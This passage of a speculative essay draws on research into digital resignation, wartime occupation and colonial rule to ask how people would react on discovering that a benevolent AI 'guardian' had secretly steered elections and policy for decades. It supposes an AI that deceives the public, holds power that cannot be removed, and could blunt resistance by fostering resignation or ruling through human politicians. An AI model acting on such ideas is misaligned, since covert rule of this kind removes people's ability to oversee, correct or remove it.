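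Draper and Turow developed the idea in *The Corporate Cultivation of Digital Resignation* (2019). They argue that resignation is a reasonable response to surveillance that people can't escape, and that companies encourage it. A company may bury what it does in jargon, or call a document a "privacy policy" when it mostly explains how little privacy customers have. A benevolent guardian might also benefit from resignation, since resigned people are easier to govern, and could encourage it by answering every complaint politely and at length without changing anything.

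In the 2015 survey, people who knew more about what marketers could do with their data were more likely to hand it over for a discount in a realistic example. Perhaps they had a better idea of how hard data collection was to avoid. If the same is true of a guardian, a public inquiry that explained exactly how it had steered elections could leave people more resigned.

Lina Dencik and Jonathan Cable found a similar mood in Britain after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by American and British intelligence agencies. *The Advent of Surveillance Realism* (2017) describes people who were uneasy about surveillance but could hardly imagine a society without it. They call this "surveillance realism". It differs from ordinary hopelessness, in which someone can think a campaign is sure to fail and still know what she would like instead. After decades under a guardian, people might no longer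 be able to describe how humans would govern without one, and children born after the discovery might never be able to.

Hatim Rahman's *The Invisible Cage* (2021) shows what people do when they can't tell how a system judges them. Rahman followed freelancers on an online labor platform for more than three years. Clients had been giving almost everyone top ratings, so the platform introduced a score based on a secret formula. The freelancers knew that the score affected their chances of finding work, but not how to improve it. Some kept experimenting, for example by changing the type or length of the contracts they took on. Others did less on the platform, so that less of their activity could lower their score. Their choice depended partly on how much they needed the platform and whether their score had already dropped.

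The freelancers who experimented weren't passive, but they tried to guess the formula rather than get rid of it. Henrik might do the same with his quota applications. He could spend years working out whether polite letters or short ones work better with the guardian, when neither may affect its decisions.

Sometimes the main obstacle to resisting a machine is people's own difficulty in giving it up. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) analyzed 2,428 posts from two online communities, one about the dangers of AI and one about chatbot addiction. The most common type of post was about people's difficulty in controlling their own use. People join such communities because they are worried, so the posts are weak evidence about the general public. But they suggest that if a guardian made life very pleasant, some people might disapprove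 of it and still be unable to turn down what it offered.

All of these people could in principle leave. Shoppers can pay cash, freelancers can look for clients elsewhere, and chatbot users can delete the app. Leaving may take a lot of time and money, and some freelancers would lose most of their income, but a few people do it, and the others know that they could. Nobody could leave a worldwide guardian, which might make resignation more common than it is among internet users. Resignation might also be less painful, because people wouldn't have to ask themselves why they hadn't left.

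### Feeling powerless and protesting anyway

Surveys suggest that many people feel the same way about AI. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center reported that 59 percent of American adults felt they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives, and 55 percent wanted more control. A second Pew survey later that year had similar results.

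There has been a great deal of organized opposition to AI in 2026, though these figures alone might suggest a resigned public. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) mentions protests in India, Britain and France, and students who booed graduation speakers for bringing up AI. San Francisco, New York State and Thailand are among the places that have temporarily halted data center construction. A few opponents have gone further, throwing acid-filled balloons at a building site in Amsterdam and vandalizing an AI research institute in Montréal.

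Luccioni and LaCroix also cite recent polls in which most Americans opposed building more data centers. If most Americans oppose them and most also feel they have little control over AI, the two groups must overlap. Opposing something in a poll takes much less effort than attending a zoning meeting, and these surveys don't show how many of the people who feel powerless also protest. Still, a large movement has formed in the same country despite the feeling of powerlessness.

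One likely reason is that the two majorities are thinking of different things. Somebody can feel powerless over whether her bank, employer and phone use AI, and still think she can stop a data center at the end of her road, because it needs a permit that her town council can refuse. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), Pi, Lichner and colleagues studied 43 cases in which people made demands of those responsible for an AI system. Local activists blocked data centers in Indiana and Missouri, and British students forced the government to withdraw an algorithm that had set their exam grades. Because the researchers looked for well-documented cases with clear demands, the study leaves out people who gave up before making any.

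Pi and colleagues found that it helped if people could point to a concrete harm and say who had caused it, and if the institution had an alternative to the system it was using. Few people could meet either condition with a guardian that had quietly steered the whole world for decades. The cannery records would be an exception, since Henrik could say exactly what the guardian had done to his father. Records like these might start more protests than proof that the guardian had decided a national election, even though the election mattered to far more people.

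Even when people won, their success was often partial or reversible. Institutions denied responsibility, played down the harm, or made a small concession and waited for the public to lose interest. Some ignored the penalty. The facial recognition company Clearview AI did not pay fines imposed under European data protection law, and regulators could do little because it had no offices or assets in the European Union. No court could enforce a judgment against a guardian that cannot be removed, either. People could still win concessions from it, such as a reopened cannery or a say in the fishing quotas, but they would keep them only as long as the guardian chose to honor the deal.

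## Accommodation under military occupation

People under military occupation have also lived with a power they could not vote out and that could take back anything it gave them. Most neither fought the occupier nor came to like it. They kept working, stood in line for food, and dealt with the occupier when they had to or when it was profitable. But occupiers mostly ruled by fear, and people often had reason to hope that another army would drive the occupiers out.

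### Adjustment, profit and collaboration in France

After defeating France in June 1940, Germany occupied three-fifths of the country, including Paris. Marshal Philippe Pétain, a hero of the First World War, governed from Vichy in the unoccupied south. He abolished parliamentary democracy and had French officials cooperate with the Germans. In November 1942, Germany occupied the south as well.

According to Delacor's (1997) review of *La France à l'heure allemande 1940-1944* (1995), the Swiss historian Philippe Burrin found that most French people looked for a way to get along with the German occupier and that outright refusal was marginal. They had expected nothing good from Nazi Germany, but they had not expected the worst either. After the war, many French people preferred to remember a nation of resisters, a memory Burrin's book challenged.

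Burrin called this behavior accommodation and described several kinds, which differed in how much choice people had and what they wanted. Some adjustment was unavoidable. A town clerk might have to carry out German orders for the town to get any coal. Other people dealt with the Germans for their own benefit. *France Under the Germans* (Publishers Weekly, 1997), a review of the English translation of Burrin's book, lists banks, labor unions, small-time entrepreneurs and petty crooks among those who came to terms with the occupier. A much smaller number collaborated politically, because they shared some of Germany's aims or wanted to use the occupation to remake France.

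It is often hard to tell where collaboration begins. Lemmes (2008), in *Collaboration in wartime France, 1940–1944*, uses the word only for cooperation that is at least partly voluntary and goes beyond what people do to survive, to live alongside soldiers they can't avoid, or to wait and see who wins. Whether someone collaborated therefore depends on what else they could have done. A builder who accepted a German contract might have gone bankrupt without it, or he might have had plenty of French customers. Lemmes studied the construction industry closely and concluded that the great majority of French companies accommodated the occupation in one way or another. Few companies supported the German cause out of conviction, and equally few really resisted.

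The same distinctions would apply under a guardian. If it ran the harbor where Henrik lands his fish, he would have to pay its fee to keep fishing. If he applied for a larger quota, he would be dealing with it for his own benefit. If he campaigned to abolish the national parliament because he thought the guardian governed better, he would be collaborating politically. An angry neighbor might call all three collaboration, but only the last would mean Henrik wanted the guardian to rule.

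Reviewers disagree about how people in occupied France felt. La Vie des idées (2011) notes that hatred of the occupier appears nowhere in one book of wartime voices. Kirkus Reviews' *Collaboration and Compromise*, a review of Burrin's book, describes the population's submission as ranging from quiet rage to active support. Both could be right, because the book of wartime voices may have left out the angriest people, and anyone who hated the Germans had good reason not to say so.

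People also supported Pétain for contradictory reasons. Some were grateful that he had stopped the invasion, while others assumed that a man with his war record must secretly support resistance. A politician who offered to negotiate with a guardian might likewise win votes both from people who admired the guardian and from people who thought he was plotting against it.

### Why nationalism did not produce general resistance

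Kocher, Lawrence and Monteiro (2018), in *Nationalism, Collaboration, and Resistance*, argue that nationalism can lead people to resist a foreign ruler, acquiesce or actively collaborate, because political leaders tie it to their other goals. They point to France, which was highly nationalistic, yet Pétain's government chose to collaborate even though it could have gone on fighting in 1940. A French conservative could want to save the nation from French communists as well as from Germany, and think that German help was worth accepting.

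Lemmes writes that Pétain's supporters blamed France's defeat on the republic and on the Popular Front, the left-wing alliance that had governed before the war. They wanted to replace parliamentary democracy with an authoritarian state, and the occupation gave them the chance. They also assumed that Germany would win the war, and hoped that cooperating early would secure France a good position in a Europe under German rule. Hitler encouraged these hopes but never intended to treat France as a partner, and Pétain's government got very little in return for cooperating.

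Germany benefited much more from the arrangement. It wanted to keep order in France with as few people as possible, and according to Delacor, the military commander had only about 22,000 occupation troops. France had roughly 40 million people, about 1,800 for each of these soldiers. Germany stationed many more troops there for the war itself, but it still relied on French police and officials to govern the country.

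The French government also made cooperation respectable. The Dutch and Norwegian governments had gone into exile, while a popular French marshal stayed and told people that cooperating was patriotic. Delacor reports that the French did not engage in broad civil disobedience like the Amsterdam strike against the persecution of Jews, or the protests by academics and medical staff in the Netherlands and Norway. These countries differed from France in many other ways, so their governments' absence may not explain the protests. But national governments would probably still exist when people discovered a guardian, and their advice could matter a great deal, because voters who would never take instructions from a machine might accept the same instructions from a prime minister they had voted for.

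Domestic rivalries would also shape the public's reaction. A party that had lost every election for twenty years might be the first to welcome the guardian's rule if it learned that the guardian shared its view of taxes. Its opponents might then hate the guardian partly because they hated the party. People who all cared about self-government could end up on opposite sides, as French nationalists did.

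Expectations about the war changed in late 1942, when the Allies landed in North Africa. According to Lemmes, membership of the openly pro-German parties had peaked that year at perhaps 150,000. Most of their middle- and upper-class members then withdrew, and those who stayed became more radical. But Pétain's government never abandoned collaboration, even when it could no longer expect Germany to win, because by then the regime would not survive a German defeat. People seem to have responded to Germany's worsening prospects mainly if they could still change sides safely.

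The course of the war changed, but the Germans also occupied the south that November and treated the French more harshly from then on, which may be why people turned against collaboration. Whatever the reason, most of those who turned away from Pétain did not join the resistance. Delacor writes that they withdrew into their shells, which is resignation rather than a slow revolt.

### How many people resisted

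Estimates of the size of the French resistance depend heavily on what counts as resisting. The American historian Robert Paxton counted those whom the French state recognized after the war as active resisters, plus those who died in the resistance. By this measure, about 2 percent of French adults were active at the resistance's peak. Including people who were willing to read underground newspapers raises the figure to about 10 percent.

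| Group | Who counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Active resisters, France | People with official recognition after the war, plus those who died | About 2% of adults |
| Wider resistance, France | The same people, plus readers of underground newspapers | About 10% of adults |
| Resisters, Belgium | Anyone involved in some form of resistance | About 5% of the population |
| Committed collaborators, France | Members of pro-German parties or militias at some point in the war | About 250,000 people |
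| Their sympathizers, France | Readers of pro-German weeklies, judging by sales | 1 to 2 million people |

Lemmes gives both figures for collaborators and credits Burrin with the estimate of sympathizers. Paxton's numbers imply that 10 percent of adults was about 2 million people. On that basis, committed collaborators made up a little over 1 percent of adults, and their sympathizers another 5 to 10 percent. The two sides were therefore similar in size, and about four-fifths of adults were on neither.

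All of these figures are rough. A farmer who hid a fugitive might never have applied for recognition, and once resistance became a source of pride, some people probably exaggerated what they had done. Buying a pro-German weekly also doesn't prove that someone agreed with it. But even if there were three times as many active resisters as Paxton estimated, more than nine in ten adults did not take an active part.

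The peak figure also doesn't show how participation changed over time. Many people joined the French resistance only in 1944, when Allied armies were about to arrive or already had. A poll in 1941 would have found far fewer resisters and could have led an observer to conclude that almost everyone had accepted the occupation for good.

### Denmark and the Channel Islands

Denmark had a milder occupation than France. Germany invaded on April 9, 1940, and the Danes surrendered within hours. The king, parliament, courts and police stayed in place, and the government cooperated in exchange for keeping control of domestic affairs. Denmark sold Germany large amounts of food, and Danes ate better than people in most of occupied Europe. In March 1943 the Germans allowed a parliamentary election. Almost 90 percent of voters took part, and the Danish Nazi party won only about 2 percent of the vote.

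In August 1943, strikes and sabotage spread through towns in Denmark. Germany demanded that the Danish government ban strikes and introduce the death penalty for sabotage. The government refused. On August 29 the Germans declared martial law, and the government stopped functioning.

Harsher treatment was probably not the main reason for the strikes, because Germany's harshest measures came in response to them. Danes had clashed with German soldiers in some towns, but Germany's prospects in the war had changed much more than its treatment of Danes. Germany had lost the battle of Stalingrad in February, and Mussolini had fallen from power in July. Many Danes had seen cooperation as the sensible way to protect their country when Germany seemed likely to dominate Europe for decades. Once it seemed likely to lose, they had less to gain from cooperation and could expect the victors to ask what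 they had done.

The strikers could not defeat the German army by themselves, but they made it impossible for their own government to go on cooperating. People under a guardian might also find that their own officials' cooperation was the only part of its rule they could end.

The Danes also acted quickly when the occupier threatened particular people and there was a practical way to help. That October the Germans set out to arrest Denmark's Jews, and Danes helped more than 7,000 of them escape across the narrow strait to Sweden. Many of the helpers had presumably gone along with the occupation for three years, so their passivity was a poor predictor of what they would do once the occupier treated people much worse and helping them had a realistic chance of success.

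In the Channel Islands, the only part of the British Isles that Germany occupied, an armed revolt had a much less realistic chance of success. There was one German soldier for every two or three civilians. In France, the ratio was about one to forty even in early 1944, when nearly a million German soldiers were stationed there. Many young island men had already left to join the British forces, and the small islands had few places to hide. Islanders defied the Germans in nonviolent ways, such as listening to forbidden radio broadcasts and sheltering escaped forced laborers. More than twenty of them died for their resistance, but nobody started an armed revolt.

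By the fall of 1944 the Allies had liberated the nearby French coast, and islanders could see that Germany was losing. They still did not rise up before the Germans surrendered in May 1945. Germany's losses elsewhere had not made the garrison easier to defeat, and anyone who expected to be free within months had a strong reason not to risk their life in a revolt. In Denmark, by contrast, the changing course of the war encouraged people to do things they were already able to do.

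### Protest and its suppression in Russian-occupied Ukraine

After Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, people protested openly in some occupied cities, including Kherson and Melitopol. Jade McGlynn, a King's College London researcher who has done extensive fieldwork on the occupation, describes the protests in an early 2026 interview with Meduza, *Ukrainian resistance to occupation has gone underground after years of brutal repression*. They lasted days or weeks, depending on the place, before Russian forces rounded people up. Some visible defiance continued into 2023, but it became increasingly impossible after that.

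Russia suppressed public opposition in occupied Ukraine with violence and surveillance. *They Came to 'Liberate' Us and Left Us with Nothing* (Friedrich, 2024), a study for the Global Public Policy Institute, describes searches, abductions and torture of people suspected of supporting Ukraine. The United Nations human rights office counted at least 15,250 civilians detained by Russian authorities between February 2022 and August 2025, according to *Thresholds of Survival*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The report concludes that sustained public activism is no longer viable.

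The timing of the protests' end helps to distinguish fear from hopelessness, which is usually hard to do. McGlynn says that in 2022 and 2023 people still believed liberation was coming, and Ukrainian troops did retake Kherson in November 2022, but the mass demonstrations had ended months earlier. In the model pB + E > C, Russia had raised C, what people stood to lose by protesting, while p, the chance that their action would help, was still fairly high. Fear was evidently enough to stop the demonstrations, so the lack of protest in occupied cities is poor evidence of how people would respond to a guardian that lets them protest safely.

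People still had to live with the occupiers. For three years Russia put growing pressure on residents to take Russian passports, by making it hard to get medical care, a job or a pension without one. SCEEUS's *Occupation, Collaboration and Resistance in Ukraine*, a 2026 commentary from a Swedish research center, reports that the Kremlin formally concluded this campaign in September 2025. By then, residents without a Russian passport risked deportation. Those who became Russian citizens had accommodated the occupation, but some of them clearly hated it. One of the people Friedrich spoke to had seen others cry as they left the passport office.

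The occupiers also offered rewards, such as higher pensions and subsidized vacations. One former resident of the Kherson region said many people had changed their views as a result, especially pensioners who had struggled on small Ukrainian pensions. An outsider can't easily tell whether these pensioners came to prefer Russian rule or only welcomed the money.

Much of daily life had little to do with politics. In the BBC's *Silent acts of resistance and fear under Russian occupation in Ukraine*, a man in Mariupol whom the reporters call Pavlo says about 95 percent of conversation in the city is about property, such as how to get an apartment back or sell it. Russian bombardment damaged many homes, and most of those buildings have since come down. Pavlo survived six gunshot wounds during the siege and stayed because of elderly relatives. He would accept an end to the war even if it meant he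 could never return to Ukraine. A woman in Melitopol told the BBC that people there were still hopeful and that her network would keep resisting.

As an occupation goes on, it becomes harder to avoid anything that might count as collaboration. Friedrich mentions someone who turned down a job as a librarian to avoid collaborating, and a waste management company that faced prosecution after liberation because it had kept operating. Ukraine made collaboration a crime in March 2022, with penalties up to life imprisonment. According to SCEEUS, critics object that the law is too vague and that it counts even firefighters as collaborators if they stay at work, although their neighbors need them. Ukrainian officials have refused to soften the law, citing national security.

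This problem would be much worse under a guardian that ran most public services, because shaming everyone who cooperated with it would mean shaming nurses and others who work in those services.

### Hope of liberation, and hatred when hope fades

Friedrich's study draws on 17 conversations with people who had lived under Russian occupation for three days to a year and a half. When she asked what had helped them cope, they mentioned having something to do, their families, keeping track of time, and the belief that the occupation would end. One person from the Kyiv region said people need a light at the end of the tunnel, however small. *Russian "Peace" in Practice* (Friedrich and Lebedeva, 2024), which uses the same interviews, reports that many participants described hope for the occupation's end as their most important way of coping.

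Isolation and false information undermined this hope. A resident of Mariupol recalled that people thought the world had forgotten them. One family in the Kharkiv region ignored an aunt who urged them to join her in Kharkiv, because they believed the city no longer existed. Friedrich and Lebedeva argue that hopelessness helps an occupier break resistance and get people to comply. The photography students and colostomy patients seemed to adapt better when a loss was final, so hope may help people endure a ruler but also keep them from adapting to its rule.

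The interviews cannot show how most people in the occupied territories feel. Friedrich found her participants through personal contacts, and they were mostly educated people with some exposure to international organizations. All opposed Russian rule, and all had either escaped or stayed until Ukrainian troops returned. Anyone who had given up hope and settled into life under Russia would be missing from the sample. Those who were liberated may also remember being more hopeful than they were.

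After Ukraine's counteroffensive failed in 2023, it became clear that liberation was not close. McGlynn says that this demoralized some people, and that most of those who still resist do so out of hatred of the occupier rather than hope. This looks like the anger without hope that drove the fighters in the Warsaw ghetto, but individual resisters' motives may not have changed. Those who resisted only out of hope may have stopped, leaving mainly the people who had hated the occupiers all along.

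Hatred may explain why someone accepts a terrible risk, but most of those who continue also have a practical reason to. They covertly help the Ukrainian army, and their help can have an effect even if their own city stays occupied for years. No one under a worldwide guardian would have an army to help. McGlynn's judgment is also based on fieldwork rather than a survey, since researchers could not safely ask a random sample of people in Melitopol whether they hate the authorities.

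Resistance has continued even as hope has faded. SCEEUS cites a March 2026 assessment by the International Centre for Defence and Security, an Estonian research institute, which found that resistance had become better organized and had increased its reach. People involved in resistance told CSIS that only about 20 percent of resistance acts become public. If this is roughly right, someone who counted only the visible acts could mistake a move into secrecy for resignation.

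### What people do when they expect rescue

Hope of outside rescue can discourage people from cooperating, even if they never resist. Suppose that a woman in an occupied town can take a well-paid job in the occupier's administration. The job is worth 10 points to her. If her own country's army returns, she will go to prison, which would be 40 points worse for her than having stayed out of the administration. If q is her estimate of the chance that the army returns, she takes the job when

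10 > 40q

She therefore refuses as long as she thinks the chance of liberation is above 25 percent. In 2022 she might put it at 60 percent and refuse. By 2025 she might put it at 10 percent and accept, even if she likes the occupier no better, is treated no differently, and would be paid no more.

If people believe the guardian is permanent, the chance of liberation, q, is zero, and no returning government will try anyone for working with it. Someone offered such a job might still refuse because of her conscience or her neighbors' contempt, which she would feel immediately rather than after a liberation. If that contempt mattered 12 points to her, she would refuse even at q = 0. Without the prospect of liberation, discouraging others from cooperating would be left entirely to neighbors, who might be harsher for that reason.

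The prospect of rescue affects resistance less predictably. It can make resisting more useful, since a small act may help an approaching army, and people who expect to win are easier to recruit. But it also gives people a reason to wait. If the army will probably arrive next month whether or not a person resists, she can stay safe and enjoy the same freedom afterward, as people on the Channel Islands could in late 1944. This is the free-rider problem again, except that she leaves the work to foreign soldiers rather than her neighbors. People who know that nobody is coming don't have this reason to wait, but they may also have no realistic way to succeed.

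### Rule without terror or rescuers

People under military occupation had much to fear, but they could often hope for rescue. A benevolent guardian might remove both the fear and the hope. If it doesn't punish protest, more people would probably protest for its own sake than did in Melitopol or Paris. But if no army can drive it out, more people would probably give up on removing it and cooperate without fear of a later trial. The first change would increase resistance and the second would reduce it, and the history of occupation does not show which effect would be stronger.

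In occupied Denmark, the Germans treated most people relatively mildly until the summer of 1943. Danes widely cooperated while Germany seemed likely to win, and the big strikes came after its prospects had worsened. This suggests that people with no hope of rescue might cooperate with a gentle ruler for a long time. But Danes still had reason to be afraid, because they knew what the Germans were doing in Poland and could do in Denmark. People living under a guardian might be bolder if they were sure it would never hurt them.

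If the guardian didn't need human labor, the public would have less to bargain with than people under German occupation had. Germany wanted Danish food, French factories and the help of local police, so officials could sometimes win better treatment by cooperating, and workers could do real damage by striking. Even so, their power was limited, and Pétain's government won few concessions by cooperating.

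The public would also have less reason to hate the guardian. The people McGlynn describes have seen Russian forces shell their cities, torture their neighbors and take away children. The guardian might have hurt comparatively few people, and many others might owe it their lives. A family that lost its livelihood to one of the guardian's plans could still hate it just as much, but such families would be scattered around the world and might never meet. Ukrainians under occupation share a country, a language and an enemy, and they can draw strength from being Ukrainian.

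The occupations were also shorter than people would expect a guardian's control to last. The German ones lasted five years at most, and almost every adult could remember life before them. Crimea has been under Russian control since 2014. A woman there whom the BBC calls Iryna says that even the youngest nursery school children now sing the Russian anthem every morning. She still wears a traditional Ukrainian embroidered blouse for video calls with friends because it reminds her of her life before the occupation, which children born since then cannot remember.

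## Colonial rule and bargaining with a power that seemed permanent

Colonial rule often lasted until no one alive remembered life before it. Japan held Taiwan for fifty years, and by the end most Taiwanese had grown up under a government that neither they nor their parents had chosen. Unlike people in occupied France, they had little reason to expect an army to free them within a few years. Many colonial subjects bargained with their rulers, often asking for a share in the government before asking them to leave.

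### Whether a foreign ruler can become legitimate

The American sociologist Michael Hechter thinks people can come to accept a foreign power's right to rule them. In *Alien Rule and Its Discontents*, a chapter of his book *Alien Rule* (2013), he defines alien rule as government by members of a different cultural group. That covers colonies and occupied countries, and he extends it to companies, university departments and families. He argues in the book that alien rule becomes legitimate to the degree that it is both effective and fair. It is effective if people have access to a growing economy and plenty of public goods that suit their culture, such as schools that teach in their own language. It is fair if the rulers respect procedural justice, which roughly means that they follow known rules, apply them evenly and let people state their case.

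By this standard, a hidden guardian could be very effective but not fair, because people can't state their case to a ruler they have never heard of. It could start to be fair once people discovered it. If it published its criteria for cod quotas and let fishermen appeal, Henrik might get a smaller quota than he did by writing polite letters and still be more willing to accept the guardian's right to decide.

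*Internal Colonialism, Alien Rule, and Famine in Ireland and Ukraine* (Hechter, 2021) lists a few foreign rulers who governed well. Medieval Genoa kept its feuding clans in check by hiring an outsider, called a podestà, to run the city for a fixed term, and its economy did much better for over a century. American occupiers helped build prosperous democracies in Japan and West Germany after 1945. A guardian might share the podestà's main advantage, since it would belong to none of the groups competing for power. But Genoa chose its podestà and could decline to hire another. Hechter's earlier article, *Alien Rule and Its Discontents* (2009), distinguishes elected alien rulers like the podestà from imposed ones, and suggests that even imposed rulers can gain legitimacy if they have incentives to rule fairly and efficiently.

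Most alien rulers have had no such incentives. Hechter (2014) concedes in the book's *Conclusion* that their record has often been lamentable, and that those who rule to exploit people will not become legitimate. He also writes that nobody seriously believes empires annexed territories for the good of the inhabitants. A guardian that meant well would lack the usual motive for governing badly, so it might do better than almost any empire. But European empires claimed to be civilizing their subjects, and people who remembered this would have reason to distrust a guardian that made a similar claim.

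### Taiwan and Korea under Japan

Hechter tested the theory on two Japanese colonies, Taiwan and Korea. Japan took Taiwan from China in 1895, annexed Korea in 1910, and lost both in 1945. Koreans resisted much more than Taiwanese did. In the spring of 1919, hundreds of thousands of Koreans joined demonstrations for independence, which Japanese forces suppressed with great violence. Taiwanese fighters resisted in the first years and rose up again in 1915, but the island had no comparable revolt after that.

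*Resistance to alien rule in Taiwan and Korea* (2009), by Hechter and two colleagues, explains this in terms of supply and demand. The supply of people available for nationalist protest grows if the foreign ruler strips local elites of their traditional authority and gives them few reasons to collaborate. Demand for self-determination falls if the ruler governs fairly and effectively. The comparison supported both ideas, since resistance was weaker where elites had better opportunities and where governance was fairer. Resistance was strongest in the earliest phases of occupation.

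If local elites matter this much, the guardian's treatment of politicians could affect how much resistance it faces. A prime minister who learns that she never really governed loses her authority, and she knows how to campaign against the guardian. She would have less reason to do so if it let her keep her ministry and a real budget.

The finding about early resistance is harder to apply. The guardian's first decades would have passed in secret, so people could start resisting only after they discovered it. Resistance to a colonial ruler may also fade because the ruler has killed, jailed or exiled the people most willing to fight, which a benevolent guardian presumably wouldn't do.

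The difference between Korea and Taiwan has other possible explanations. Korea had been a kingdom under a single dynasty for five centuries, while Taiwan was a frontier island that China's Qing dynasty gave up after losing a war. The Scholar's Stage blog post *Understanding Taiwanese Nationalism* points out that the Qing were Manchus ruling a multiethnic empire, and that nationalism played little part in their rule. Taiwanese people had therefore exchanged one distant dynasty for another, while Koreans had lost their own state. If that explains the difference, citizens of democracies would react to a guardian more as Koreans did, because they too would feel that they had lost their own government.

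Cause and effect could also run the other way, since a ruler can more safely be fair where few people resist. Japan did govern Korea more mildly for a while after 1919, and allowed Korean-language newspapers again, but it did so in response to that year's uprising.

Later memories are an unreliable guide to what people thought at the time. Some Taiwanese have spoken well of Japanese rule, and *Japan as "Self" or "the Other" in Yoshinori Kobayashi's On Taiwan* (Hwang, 2010) examines the controversy over a Japanese comic book that praised it. Hwang asks how people came to tell one version of the colonial past while others dropped out. *Nations After Democracy* (Jo, 2024) describes how the autocrats who governed South Korea and Taiwan after 1945 spread their own accounts of the colonial era to build support. Chinese Nationalist troops also killed thousands of people in Taiwan in 1947, so an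 old man who says the Japanese governed well may be remembering the 1930s or complaining about Nationalist rule.

### A laboratory test

Historians can seldom separate the effect of a ruler's foreignness from that of other factors, such as how he came to power. *The Legitimacy of Alien Rulers* (Horne, Ben-Nun Bloom and colleagues, 2016) reports a laboratory experiment designed to isolate it, which tested whether college students in the United States and Israel treated alien rulers as less legitimate than native ones. Participants complied less with alien rulers, and the ability to punish did not make up the difference.

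Punishment may have had some effect, but it did not close the gap. The result also doesn't refute Hechter, one of the researchers. His theory is that foreign rulers overcome their disadvantage through a long record of governing well, and no laboratory session lasts long enough to build one. People may also obey a ruler they consider illegitimate, or disobey one they respect because they want something else more.

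Nobody knows how large a guardian's disadvantage would be, because it is not a member of a foreign human group. People might find a machine more alien than any foreigner, but they might also resent it less because it has no homeland that profits at their expense. If the disadvantage is real, the guardian would have a reason to keep governing through human politicians after its discovery, because people might follow the same order more readily from one of their own.

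### Equality first, independence later

In late 1945, delegates met in Paris to write a new constitution for France and decide the future of its empire. People in the colonies wanted very different things, as Lawrence describes in *Imperial Rule and the Politics of Nationalism* (2013). Ho Chi Minh had just declared Vietnam independent, and a Moroccan party was demonstrating for independence. But leaders from Martinique, Guadeloupe, Guiana and Réunion wanted their territories to become departments, like those of mainland France. African leaders elsewhere asked for the political rights of French citizens while keeping their own cultures. Léopold Sédar Senghor, a deputy from Senegal, urged Africans to "assimilate, do not be assimilated".

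According to the publisher's summary of Cooper's *Citizenship between Empire and Nation*, African leaders worked to abolish the distinction between a colonial "subject" and a "citizen", then used their new status to claim social, economic and political equality. In principle, they could be citizens without following French law on marriage and inheritance.

Adria Lawrence, a political scientist, argues that these demands were a real alternative to independence rather than a timid first step toward it. Reformers wanted to democratize the colonial state, while nationalists wanted to take it over. Even in Algeria, where the army and settlers killed thousands of people after a nationalist demonstration turned violent in May 1945, some organizations still asked for reform. Within twenty years, Lawrence notes, movements for independence had replaced movements for equality in most French territories.

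Her explanation has two parts. Colonial leaders began to demand independence when and where France had refused to treat them as political equals, and people mostly mobilized for it when something disrupted French control. During the Second World War, foreign forces occupied eleven French colonies, and nine of them had nationalist outbursts. None of the twenty-one colonies that stayed under French control did. Reviewers debate this explanation with her in *Roundtable, Volume VII, No. 18* (McAllister, MacDonald and colleagues, 2015).

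Lawrence also collected monthly data on nationalist incidents in Morocco from 1934 to 1956. Incidents were more likely, and more likely to be large demonstrations, when French authority was disrupted. In quieter times, activists used religious and secular holidays as cover. French officials could easily misread the quiet. In November 1942 they reported that Moroccans' attachment to France was "deeper and more sincere than ever", but a little over a year later Moroccans founded the party that demanded independence.

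Paul MacDonald, one of the reviewers, doubts how widely the first part of the explanation applies. The places that received full equality were small and had mostly been French for a long time. The explanation also fits the British Empire less well. India stayed under British control throughout the war and had mass nationalist protests right after it. Britain lost Malaya to Japan, but quickly restored its authority there and calmed nationalist demands with constitutional concessions. Harris Mylonas, another reviewer, suggests that France may have granted equality where people were less likely to want independence anyway, for example because a small island depended on France for its security.

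Lawrence replies that the evidence extends beyond small islands. In 1946, France made the people of its African colonies citizens of a new French Union, which promised equality but did not fully deliver it. As long as their leaders were making progress, these leaders kept asking for greater equality rather than independence. MacDonald sees the same history as a sign that no partial concession would ever have satisfied them. Both may be right, since people can keep demanding more of a voice without wanting independence.

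People who demand a voice in a government accept that it will continue, while others want it to end. If the guardian cannot be removed, only the demand for a voice can be met. But Lawrence's work suggests that how the guardian responds to that demand could determine how many people call for its removal. A woman who would have been satisfied with a vote on carbon emissions might start calling for the guardian's removal after it rejected her third petition.

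The guardian might expect to get away with refusing people a voice, because it could prevent the kind of disruption that gave people in French colonies their chance. Taiwan's history partly supports this. Between 1921 and 1934, Taiwanese activists sent the Japanese parliament fifteen petitions for an elected Taiwanese assembly. Japan never allowed the assembly, and no mass independence movement followed before Japan lost the Second World War. If the guardian never lost control, people who had given up on getting a voice might show as little of their hostility as Moroccans did in 1942.

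Demanding equality would also mean something different under a guardian. Algerians could demand the vote that French settlers already had. A guardian would exclude everybody, so people would have no privileged group to compare themselves with, unless it favored its engineers or those who cooperated early. People would have to work out for themselves what a fair share in its decisions would be. Some might accept a right to be consulted, while others would want binding votes, perhaps on everything except whether the guardian stays.

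### The Xhosa cattle-killing

After force had failed, some colonized peoples looked for other ways to remove their rulers. In 1890, many Lakota in the United States joined the Ghost Dance, which they believed would bring back the dead and the buffalo. The most disastrous of these movements arose among the Xhosa, in what is now the Eastern Cape of South Africa. By 1853, the Xhosa had fought eight wars against Boer and British colonists. In the eighth, many had trusted a prophet named Mlanjeni, who promised to protect them from British bullets.

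In April 1856, a girl of about fifteen called Nongqawuse said that strangers she met near a river had told her the dead would rise, bringing fresh cattle and grain, if people killed their cattle, destroyed their corn and stopped planting. Sarhili, the Xhosa king, supported her. When nothing happened on the promised day, many believers blamed those who had kept their animals, and the killing went on. Nothing happened on a final date in February 1857 either.

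In *The Dead Will Arise* (1989), the standard history, Jeff Peires estimates that about 85 percent of Xhosa men killed their cattle, about 400,000 animals in all, and that some 40,000 people starved to death. Tens of thousands more went to the Cape Colony to look for work. The governor, Sir George Grey, helped the starving largely on condition that they agreed to work for colonists. He also imprisoned chiefs and gave much of their land to settlers.

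Historians still disagree about why so many people took part. Colonial officials claimed that chiefs had planned the famine to drive their people into another war. Many Xhosa have long believed that Grey tricked Nongqawuse. Peires rejects both theories, although he thinks Grey exploited the disaster ruthlessly. He attributes much of the participation to lungsickness, a cattle disease that had arrived on a European ship in 1853. Many herds were dying anyway, and people believed that witchcraft had contaminated the animals, so slaughtering the sick cattle before healthy ones came made sense to them.

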